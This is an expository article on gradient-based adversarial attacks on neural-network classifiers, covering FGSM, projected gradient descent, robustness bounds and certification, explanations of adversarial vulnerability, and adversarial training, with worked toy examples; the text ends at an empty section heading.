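# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on neural networks: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, and their use in testing fairness

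## Adversarial examples and what an attack measures

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph that an image classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After they add a faint pattern to the pixels, the same classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

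Gradient-based attacks are a common way to find such inputs. They use the model's derivatives to work out which small change to the input will alter the output most. The two basic ones are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small ones. Both can be used to test a model, and researchers have adapted both to test individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar scores. In any such test, if the attack finds nothing, the model may be sound or the attack may have failed.

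### A classifier and its two gradients

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers x, such as pixel brightnesses or the entries on a loan application, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the values before it and applies a simple nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier's answer is the label with the highest score. The symbol θ denotes all the adjustable numbers, mostly the weights in those sums.

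The loss measures how wrong the network is, and is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write it as J(θ, x, y) for weights θ, input x and correct label y. Training holds the data fixed, takes the derivative of J with respect to the weights, and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attack instead holds the weights fixed, takes the derivative with respect to the input features, and changes the input to increase the loss. The derivative used in the attack, ∂J/∂x, is called the input gradient. Backpropagation computes both derivatives efficiently.

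A toy loan model shows the difference. Let it have two features, weights (3, −1) and no hidden layers, so that its score is z = 3x₁ − x₂. It approves the loan when z is positive, and its probability for "approve" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An applicant with features (0.2, 0.4) gets z = 0.2 and a probability of 0.55. Suppose that "approve" is the correct answer and that the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Then:

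- the gradient with respect to the weights is −0.45 times the input, or (−0.09, −0.18);
- the input gradient is −0.45 times the weights, or (−1.35, 0.45).

Training would use the gradient with respect to the weights to raise both weights a little. An attacker uses the gradient with respect to the inputs, which shows that the loss grows if x₁ falls and x₂ rises. Moving each feature by 0.1 in those directions gives (0.1, 0.5), the score drops to −0.2, and the model rejects the loan.

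### Which changes count

The change in that example is the vector (−0.1, 0.1), and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The max-norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs, which is 0.1 here. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is about 0.14. The difference hardly matters with two features, but in an image of 784 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a max-norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8. A limit on the max-norm lets the attacker change every feature by the full amount, while under a Euclidean limit, a larger change to one feature leaves less room to change the others.

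The perturbation set is the set of changes the attacker may make. In the most common version, each feature may change by at most ε. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also require the result to be a valid input, so a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot become 1.2.

Goodfellow and colleagues justify limiting perturbations to a small norm by the precision of the data. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when every pixel differs by less than that. A more general justification appeals to human judgement. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) formally defines an adversarial example as an input close to the original that a human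 labels the same as the original but the network labels differently. Nobody can ask a human to label every candidate, so in practice the norm serves as a rough substitute for that judgement. Mądry and Kolter point out that a rotation might also count as a harmless change; they call the choice of allowed changes an important question and put it aside. Robustness is therefore relative to the chosen set of perturbations, and a network that withstands every change within ε may still misclassify a slightly rotated image.

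The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or none and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Plain gradient attacks are white-box because computing ∂J/∂x requires the model's weights. NIST acknowledges that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but says the main reason to make it is to test a system against the worst-case adversary. An organisation that audits its own model already has the weights. Keeping a model secret is also weak protection because, as Mądry and Kolter note, outsiders can reconstruct it from its answers or build adversarial examples from queries alone.

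The usual summary of such a test is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on the attack as well as the network, so a weaker attack on the same network gives a higher number.

### The discovery of 2013

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Mądry and Kolter also credit Biggio and colleagues, who published in the same year, for early work on the subject, and list related work going back to 2004.

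Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they sought the change r with the smallest Euclidean norm such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Because this is hard to solve exactly, they approximated it by minimising c·|r| plus the loss for label l, where the constant c sets the weight of the change's size relative to the loss. They also searched over c. They did the minimisation with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that improves its answer over many gradient evaluations.

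The attack by Szegedy and colleagues worked on every sample they tried, across three families of network, and the changed images were hard to tell from the originals. Two of their handwritten-digit networks, each with two hidden layers, misclassified all the training images after adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel. Gaussian noise of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as large, produced errors of only about 5%, so a test using only random noise would have made those networks look quite stable. The researchers describe the adversarial inputs as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

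The obvious remedy was to add adversarial examples to the training data, but the examples have to be regenerated as the weights change during training. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the amount of computation L-BFGS needed made extensive experiments of this kind difficult. A much faster method would therefore be useful, even if its answers were rougher.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

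A single adversarial example refutes the claim that a network classifies a picture correctly under every change within ε, no matter how the attacker found the example. Anyone can check the refutation by measuring the change, running the network on the changed picture, and reading the label it gives.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that it cannot guarantee that the region around an input is free of adversarial examples, because a stronger attack might find one. Stronger attacks have often done so. Tjeng and colleagues recall several defences that seemed successful when published but that new attacks later broke. In some cases the defence had only made the gradients useless to the attacker, a fault known as gradient masking, without removing the adversarial examples.

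Let M be the highest loss that any allowed change to an input x can cause. An attack returns one allowed change r, and the loss at x + r cannot exceed M. That loss is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, but the attack does not limit how far below M it can be.

A certificate gives an upper bound on M. The exact set of outputs that a network can produce over a region of inputs has a complicated shape, so a typical certifier encloses it in a larger, simpler shape and finds the worst point there. That point is at least as bad as M. If it is harmless, no attack within the perturbation set can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. If it is harmful, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce that output from inputs in the region.

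Szegedy and colleagues already had an upper bound of this kind. For each layer, they computed the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. The product of these factors limits how much the whole network can stretch a difference. A small product guarantees that there are no adversarial examples within some radius. For the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, an image classifier of the period, the factors range from 2.75 to 11 and their product is roughly 790,000, even without counting the normalisation layers. A bound this large is valid but nearly useless, and Szegedy and colleagues stress that it does not imply that adversarial examples exist.

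When a network is small enough, its exact error rate on adversarial examples can be computed and shown on one line with the rate found by an attack and the bound proved by a certificate. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact rate by translating the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. These variables represent whether each ReLU is on or off. Given enough time, the solver finds either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists for each test image. The line below shows the percentage of test images that a small handwritten-digit network gets wrong when every pixel can change by up to 0.3.

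```
 11.40%                      22.70%  25.79%                 35.03%
----|---------------------------|-------|----------------------|--->
no attack                      PGD    exact               certificate
```

PGD made the network misclassify 22.70% of the digits, but the true figure is 25.79%, so PGD missed adversarial examples within the limit for about 3% of the test set. The best earlier certificate guaranteed only that the error was no higher than 35.03%. It could not verify about 9% of the digits, although the network classifies them correctly under every allowed change. In terms of robust accuracy, the true value is 74.21%, which PGD overestimates at 77.30%, while the certificate guarantees only 64.97%.

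PGD's shortfall varies, so it can't be corrected by adding a constant. For networks of the same design, each trained for its own limit, it was 0.27 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 9.76 at ε = 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD is much more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example is close to the edge of the permitted region. Better attacks narrow the gap. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that correcting three technical faults in PGD changed the measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points, and in one case brought it within 0.46 points of the verified figure, a gap that could be measured only because the verified figure was known.

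Exact answers take a lot of computation. The digit network has 4,804 ReLUs, and checking the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors. Smaller networks can also be hard to check. On another digit network with just 500 ReLUs, the solver ran out of time so often that Tjeng and colleagues could only place the true error between 14.36% and 30.81%. For most networks of practical size, an interval like that is the best result available, and often only its lower end can be found.

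The two kinds of evidence can check each other. A certifier that works by enclosure sometimes reports a violation that does not exist. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to catch these false alarms by running the alleged counterexample through the network and checking the output. Attacks can also expose faulty certificates. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that one valid adversarial example inside a certified radius contradicts the certificate. The certificate's lower bound is then above the attack's upper bound, so there must be an error somewhere.

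### One input or all inputs

Everything so far has been about changes around a given input. Fukuda and colleagues compare this local robustness with global robustness. Local robustness requires that every input within ε of a fixed reference input get the same label. Global robustness requires that any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in the input space, have output scores that differ by at most δ.

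The switch from labels to scores should be deliberate, because requiring equal labels for all close pairs of inputs would rule out every useful classifier. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a decision boundary, and nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of it get different labels. Their scores can still be similar, so a useful classifier can meet a requirement of similar scores.

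*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) observes that a local robustness check covers only individual points in an infinite space, and its results need not carry over to unchecked points. Robust accuracy has the same limitation because it averages local results over a test set. It can mislead even about that set. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* notes that a robust accuracy of 90% at ε = 4/255 gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack.

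Global properties are significantly harder to check, and they cover all inputs, including meaningless ones. The property studied in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) covers images of pure noise as well as real pictures, so a violation may involve an input that would never occur in use.

An attacker testing a global property has two problems to solve. The inner problem is to find the worst allowed change to one fixed input, which FGSM and PGD address. The outer problem is to find the worst case, or the share of bad cases, over all inputs. Even an attack that solved the inner problem perfectly at ten thousand test points would leave the outer problem unsolved, because there could be a worse case near some other input. Individual fairness is a global property because it covers every pair of similar people, including people who aren't in any test data.

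## The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM as a cheap alternative to the L-BFGS search. It computes the input gradient only once.

### Deriving the step

Fix the network's weights, an input x with n features, and its correct label. The attacker wants the change r that makes the loss J(x + r) as large as possible, while moving no feature by more than ε. This is hard to solve exactly for a large network, so FGSM replaces the loss with its linear approximation at x:

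J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ

Here g is the input gradient. J(x) is fixed, so the attacker only needs to maximise the sum. Each rᵢ appears in one term and has its own limit, which means that the attacker can choose every rᵢ separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ|. The best change is therefore

r = ε · sign(g)

where sign(g) replaces each entry of g with +1, −1 or 0. The linear approximation rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

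The sizes of the gradient entries affect this gain but not the step. A pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, because under this limit moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The result is still the best change for the linear approximation, since each pixel has its own interval.

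In the toy loan model, the input gradient is (−1.35, 0.45). With ε = 0.1, the step is (−0.1, 0.1), and the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.1 × (1.35 + 0.45) = 0.18. The loss actually rises by 0.20, from 0.60 to 0.80. The approximation error is small here because the model is simple and the step is short.

The attack takes only one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, so people still use FGSM when they need many adversarial examples. To make it faster, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) skip the backward pass in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* and predict the gradient from the network's hidden values with a linear regression. They report a 532% increase in throughput while recovering much of FGSM's attack performance.

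### Steps for other limits

The formula uses the sign only because the limit applies to each feature separately. Other limits lead to different steps. The last column shows the step that each limit gives for the loan model with ε = 0.1.

| Limit on the change | Best step | Gain in the linear approximation | Step and gain in the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature moves by at most ε | ε · sign(g) | ε × sum of the absolute entries of g | (−0.1, 0.1), gain 0.18 |
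| Euclidean norm at most ε | ε · g / (Euclidean norm of g) | ε × Euclidean norm of g | (−0.095, 0.032), gain 0.14 |
| Absolute changes add up to at most ε | ε in the feature with the largest absolute gradient entry, with the sign of that entry | ε × largest absolute entry of g | (−0.1, 0), gain 0.135 |

The Euclidean row follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The sum g₁r₁ + … + gₙrₙ is at most the norm of g times the norm of r, and it reaches that value when r points in the same direction as g. For the limit on the total change, the sum is at most the largest |gᵢ| times the total change. The attacker reaches that value by putting the entire change into the feature with the largest |gᵢ|, or into either one if two features tie.

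Tanay and Griffin (2016) use the Euclidean step in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* because people notice how many pixels have changed as well as the largest change to any one pixel. Using the same ε under different norms does not make the error rates comparable.

### When one step is enough

For logistic regression, the kind of model in the loan example, FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly. When the correct class is positive, the loss always rises as the score, or logit, z = w·x + b falls. Maximising the loss therefore means minimising z, which, unlike the loss, is linear in x.

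If w = (2, −1), b = 0 and x = (0.3, 0.2), the logit is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the model correctly chooses the positive class. To lower the logit, the attacker reduces the first feature and raises the second, each by ε = 0.15, which gives (0.15, 0.35). The logit falls by 0.15 × (2 + 1) = 0.45 to −0.05, so the model now chooses the wrong class.

With ε = 0.13, the attack lowers the logit by only 0.39, to 0.01, which is still positive. No other change within the limit could lower it further, so in this case the failed attack proves that no adversarial example exists within that limit. The smallest ε that can bring this input to the boundary is 0.4/3, or about 0.133.

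That guarantee no longer holds if the function has even one bend. Suppose that changing one feature by r gives the score 0.2 + r − 10·max(0, r − 0.1), where a positive score is again correct, and let ε = 0.15. At r = 0 the score increases with r, so FGSM moves the feature down to r = −0.15, where the score is 0.05 and the answer is still correct. Moving the feature up by 0.15, which is also within the limit, would have lowered the score to −0.15 and made the answer wrong. FGSM misses this adversarial example because the gradient at r = 0 contains no information about the bend at r = 0.1.

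### Why small changes add up

A change of 0.15 to each of two features is fairly noticeable. Goodfellow and colleagues explain how much smaller changes can have a large effect in an image. If a linear score has n weights with average absolute size m, the FGSM step moves the score by εmn. This effect grows with n, while the max-norm of the change stays at ε.

Let m be 0.05 and ε be 0.25. With two features, the score moves by 0.025. With 784 pixels, it moves by 9.8, which is enough to change a very confident prediction.

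Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. If every weight has size m and each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the effect on the score averages zero and has a typical size of about εm√n. For 784 pixels that is 0.35, or 1/28 of the effect of FGSM. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that networks which withstood heavy noise failed under much smaller adversarial changes.

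### The original results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on two standard image collections of the time, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The models they attacked included a shallow softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers and computes one linear score per class, and a maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums.

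| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These figures are historical and are not a guide to current networks, and the values of ε need careful interpretation. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so a change of ε = 0.25 is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that the digits are almost purely black and white and people can still read them. Preprocessing left the CIFAR-10 images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so ε = 0.1 there does not mean a tenth of the brightness range.

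Averaging several networks barely helped. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted one member.

FGSM takes so little computation that Goodfellow and colleagues could also generate new adversarial examples throughout training, which had been impractical with L-BFGS. They gave equal weight to the loss on each ordinary image and the loss on its FGSM version. The error rate of a maxout network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although this apparently compares networks of different sizes, since they had enlarged the layers from 240 units to 1,600 for this training. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

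The 17.9% is only a lower bound on the newly trained network's error under an ideal attack, and the paper's data show that the true figure is higher. FGSM examples made with the original network's gradients caused 19.6% errors on the new network. An ideal attack would do at least as well, so FGSM with the new network's own gradients was missing some adversarial examples. Networks can learn to resist one-step attacks while remaining vulnerable to others, so a low error rate under FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness.

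### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas researchers had previously suspected the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Components such as the ReLU are designed to be nearly linear because this makes training easier. If this makes a trained network behave almost linearly around an ordinary image, the εmn argument applies, and a small perturbation to every pixel can change the network's prediction.

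Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy counted the success of FGSM as evidence for the linear hypothesis, since they had derived the attack from a linear approximation. They also moved a digit image along the FGSM direction and found that the scores changed almost piecewise linearly with ε, and that the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples occur only in tiny, isolated regions. A later theoretical paper, *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), also describes the success of a single step as experimental confirmation of the linear hypothesis.

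It is easy to check that the step works. But the claim that linearity is the reason adversarial examples exist depends on premises about dimension and the shape of trained networks, which a successful attack does not establish.

### Does dimension make a classifier vulnerable?

Tanay and Griffin object that the εmn argument leaves out the original score w·x, which also grows with n if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The ratio of the perturbation's effect to the original score then stays constant, and so does the change per pixel needed to flip the answer.

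They tested this by training linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, one on 28 × 28 pixel images and one on the same images enlarged to 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took a change with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. In both cases, this is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool with 51 times as many pixels.

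I would be wrong to read too much into that experiment, however, since enlarging an image adds pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours.

Whether high dimension makes a linear function vulnerable depends on how its weights relate to the data. If the weights line up with the image, as they do for a classifier that has learned what a 3 looks like, the contributions to the score w·x reinforce each other, and the score grows in proportion to the input dimension n, as fast as the effect of the perturbation. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the contributions largely cancel and the score grows only like √n, so the effect of the perturbation overtakes it as n increases.

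Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions that has no adversarial examples. Each image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise and gives equal weight to every pixel in the right half. Moving an image along the classifier's gradient to the decision boundary turns the right half grey, which a human would also call halfway between the classes. Although this problem is artificial, it refutes the claim that linearity in a high-dimensional space is sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

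Their own explanation is that the boundary is tilted. Suppose each image has a feature a, which is +1 or −1 and determines the class, and a feature b, which is almost always zero. The rules "a > 0" and "a + 100b > 0" classify such data equally well, but under the second rule the image (1, 0) changes class as soon as b falls just below −0.01. Both rules are linear. The second is fragile because it gives a large weight to b, which hardly varies in the data, so ordinary test images do not reveal the problem.

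### Are networks linear along the step?

The other premise is that a trained network is nearly linear between an image and its FGSM version. This can be checked for a ReLU network because it consists of many linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds every point on a line where the network passes from one piece to another.

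They applied it to the line from each test image to a misclassified FGSM version, and to a line of the same length in a random direction. The line to the FGSM version crossed many pieces, whereas the strict form of the premise implies that the image and its FGSM version lie on the same piece. For a normally trained network, the line in the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than the random one, with a median ratio of 1.36.

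Crossing many pieces would matter little if they all had similar slopes, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path to the altered image. The average error was above 250%, and they conclude that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false. They also found that the same change in input crosses up to five times fewer pieces in networks trained to resist attacks. If excessive linearity were the problem, one would expect it to cross more pieces in those networks.

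This is strong evidence against near-linearity in every direction, but FGSM only requires the slope along its own path to keep the right sign until the input reaches the decision boundary. The gradient's components in other directions can change greatly without affecting this, and an error averaged over whole gradients does not distinguish those changes from changes along the path.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, prove that a gradient step finds adversarial examples in networks with random weights. Their proof requires the network to be approximately linear only along the gradient direction. They also point out that arguments based purely on high-dimensional geometry explain why most inputs lie close to a decision boundary, but not why one gradient step should find it.

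Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give a proof for random convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition. The simpler version, which follows the gradient continuously, has a short core. Let the sign of the network's output determine the class. With high probability:

- the output at the input has size at most a;
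- the gradient there has length at least C;
- within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. A more technical argument shows that a single step is enough, with probability at least 0.95.

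The proof assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covers ReLU networks and attributes their adversarial examples to near-linearity, but leaves open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. The linear explanation is therefore supported by proof for random networks, but the measurements by Sotoudeh and Thakur count against it for trained ones.

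People still infer linearity from the success of FGSM. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which studies ways of altering data so that networks learn little from it, uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM as a measure of how linear a network is. But that drop also depends on the size of the gradient and the distance to the boundary. In the logistic regression example, the model is perfectly linear, yet FGSM with ε = 0.15 flips the input (0.3, 0.2) but not (0.6, 0.2), whose logit falls only from 1.0 to 0.55.

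### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers investigate superposition as a possible cause of adversarial vulnerability. Superposition occurs when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated concepts, and their overlaps add up to a large effect on the one the attacker wants to change.

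In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly.

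Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner test of the linear explanation in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, although that was not their main aim. Their toy network has two linear layers, and the correct class of any input follows from a simple sum, so they can tell whether an attack has caused a real mistake. They found adversarial examples when the middle layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, but 1,000 attempts at every tested ε produced none when it had one dimension per class. Both networks are linear, so linearity cannot explain the difference.

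In the vulnerable networks, the attacks closely matched the Euclidean step calculated from the weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would mean identical directions). Real image classifiers matched the theory less closely. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual pattern of an attack was 0.89 when the network had a two-dimensional bottleneck layer, but only 0.16 when that layer had ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. They think linearity lets gradient attacks work, while the overlaps determine which directions the network is sensitive to.

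Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric cause instead. They estimated the dimension of the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural images of a class. A set that nearly fills the space passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation across existing networks, and it could arise because robust training lowers the sets' dimension as a side effect.

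Salvatore and colleagues say there is no consensus on the cause. They also question the linear explanation. If a network's scores were linear throughout the perturbation set, a single step would reach the worst point for any chosen pair of classes, so further steps towards the same wrong class would not help. But attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one are more effective than FGSM, which suggests that the slope changes substantially within the set.

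## Projected gradient descent

FGSM uses one gradient for the whole distance ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so each linear approximation only has to hold over a short distance. The method is called "descent" because optimisation usually aims to minimise a function, and an attacker who increases the loss is minimising its negative.

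Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied FGSM repeatedly in small steps and called the result the basic iterative method. The attack starts at the unchanged image. At each step it moves every pixel by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, then pulls any pixel that has moved further than ε back to that limit. At ε = 16 it takes 20 steps. They compared it with FGSM on 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest values of ε, but increasing ε had little further effect until it passed 32. The iterative attack did better than FGSM when ε was below 48.

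Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point near the image instead. PGD usually refers to this version, although some papers use the two names interchangeably.

### The algorithm

The attacker has an input x with correct label y, and chooses a limit ε, a step size α, a number of steps k and a number of runs R. Under a max-norm limit, the attack goes as follows:

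1. Pick a starting change r at random, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient g of the loss at x + r.
3. Replace r with r + α · sign(g).
4. If r is now outside the perturbation set, project it back.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until k steps are complete.
6. Start again from line 1 with a new random change, until R runs are complete.
7. Return the change with the highest loss.

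Line 3 is an FGSM step with α in place of ε. For logistic regression, every step has the same direction, so with enough steps PGD produces the same adversarial example as FGSM.

Line 7 needs care when used to measure robust accuracy, because a run with a higher loss can still leave the answer correct. Suppose there are three labels. One run gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 and the others 0.30 and 0.25, so the loss is 0.80 and the answer is correct. Another run gives the correct label 0.48 and a wrong one 0.52, so the loss is only 0.73 but the answer is wrong. An evaluator should therefore count an input as misclassified if any run produced a wrong answer, whatever the loss.

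Projection replaces r with the nearest change in the perturbation set. Under a max-norm limit the set is a box, and projecting means clipping each feature's change to between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.1, the change (0.12, −0.05) becomes (0.1, −0.05). Under a Euclidean limit the set is a ball, and projecting means scaling a longer change down to length ε. The same change has length 0.13, so multiplying it by 0.1/0.13 gives (0.092, −0.038). If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker also clips x + r to that range. This cannot violate either limit, because the original pixel is in the range and clipping only moves the new value closer to the original.

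Under a Euclidean limit, line 3 uses the Euclidean version of the FGSM step, with length α. Mądry and colleagues note that fixing this length makes the step size easier to tune.

### Step size and restarts

An example with a single feature shows why shorter steps help. Suppose the attacker can change the feature by δ, with |δ| ≤ 0.2, and the loss is δ(0.15 − δ). (Adding a constant would keep the loss positive and change nothing else.) The loss is 0 at δ = 0, peaks at about 0.0056 at δ = 0.075, and then falls. Its slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM takes the full step to δ = 0.2, where the loss is −0.01, lower than it would be without any attack.

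An attack that starts at δ = 0 and takes steps of 0.05 first reaches 0.05, where the loss is 0.005 and the slope is still positive. The second step reaches 0.10, where the loss is again 0.005 but the slope is negative, so the third step returns to 0.05. The attack then alternates between these two points on either side of the peak. With steps of 0.01, it would take seven steps to reach 0.07 and then alternate between 0.07 and 0.08, where the loss is 0.0056. A smaller step size gets closer to the peak but requires more steps.

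Taking smaller steps doesn't help if the gradient at the starting point points in the wrong direction. In the earlier example of a function with one bend, the only adversarial examples within ε = 0.15 lie above r = 0.133. The basic iterative method misses them at any step size because it starts at r = 0 and follows the same slope as FGSM. A random start succeeds if it falls between the bend at 0.1 and the limit at 0.15, which is one sixth of the permitted interval. One run with a random start misses with probability 5/6, and 20 independent runs all miss with probability (5/6)²⁰, or about 2.6%.

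The step size has to suit the number of steps. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at different limits, they took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100. These add up to 2.5ε, so the attack can cross a pixel's permitted interval, which is 2ε wide, from any starting point with some movement left. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) mostly uses steps of 0.15ε for the basic iterative method, according to its supplement. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) tried six step sizes from ε down to ε/75 and found that ε/10 worked best on average under a max-norm limit and ε/4 under a Euclidean one.

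An average can hide large differences between networks. Croce and Hein also attacked a CIFAR-10 network whose outputs they had rescaled to avoid a numerical problem. Its accuracy under PGD was 12.9% with steps of ε/10 but only 2.5% with steps of ε/2, so testing only the smaller step size would have given about five times the accuracy.

### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wanted networks that resist every change in a perturbation set S, and wrote this aim as one formula:

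min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over r in S of J(θ, x + r, y) ]

The inner problem is the maximisation inside the brackets, and the minimisation finds weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Mądry and colleagues call the minimisation the "outer" problem. It is part of training, unlike the outer problem of searching all inputs for the worst case in a finished network.

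Formulas of this type go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939. Mądry and colleagues credit three groups, led by Huang, Shaham and Lyu, with applying one explicitly to adversarial examples in 2015. Those groups mostly solved the inner problem with a single linear step, much like FGSM, while Mądry and colleagues used PGD.

The resulting method, adversarial training, runs PGD against the current weights for each batch of training images, computes the gradient with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and updates the weights. In the toy loan model, the attacked applicant is (0.1, 0.5) and the gradient is −0.55 times that, or (−0.055, −0.275). For the original applicant it was (−0.09, −0.18). Adversarial training therefore raises the weight of 3 more slowly than ordinary training would, and moves the weight of −1 towards zero faster. Both differences make the score less sensitive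 to small changes in the input.

Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies using this update to lower the worst-case loss, even though the worst change depends on the weights. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single change r* is the worst, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + r*, with r* held fixed.

Neither condition strictly holds here. ReLU networks have kinks, and PGD may find only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that training practically never lands exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller part of S, so the theorem applies there. The second reply shows only that the update helps against an attacker confined to that part. Their better evidence is that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

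Adversarial training is also slow. With k steps of PGD per image, it takes k + 1 times as long as ordinary training, so training with 40 steps takes 41 times as long.

### What Mądry and colleagues measured

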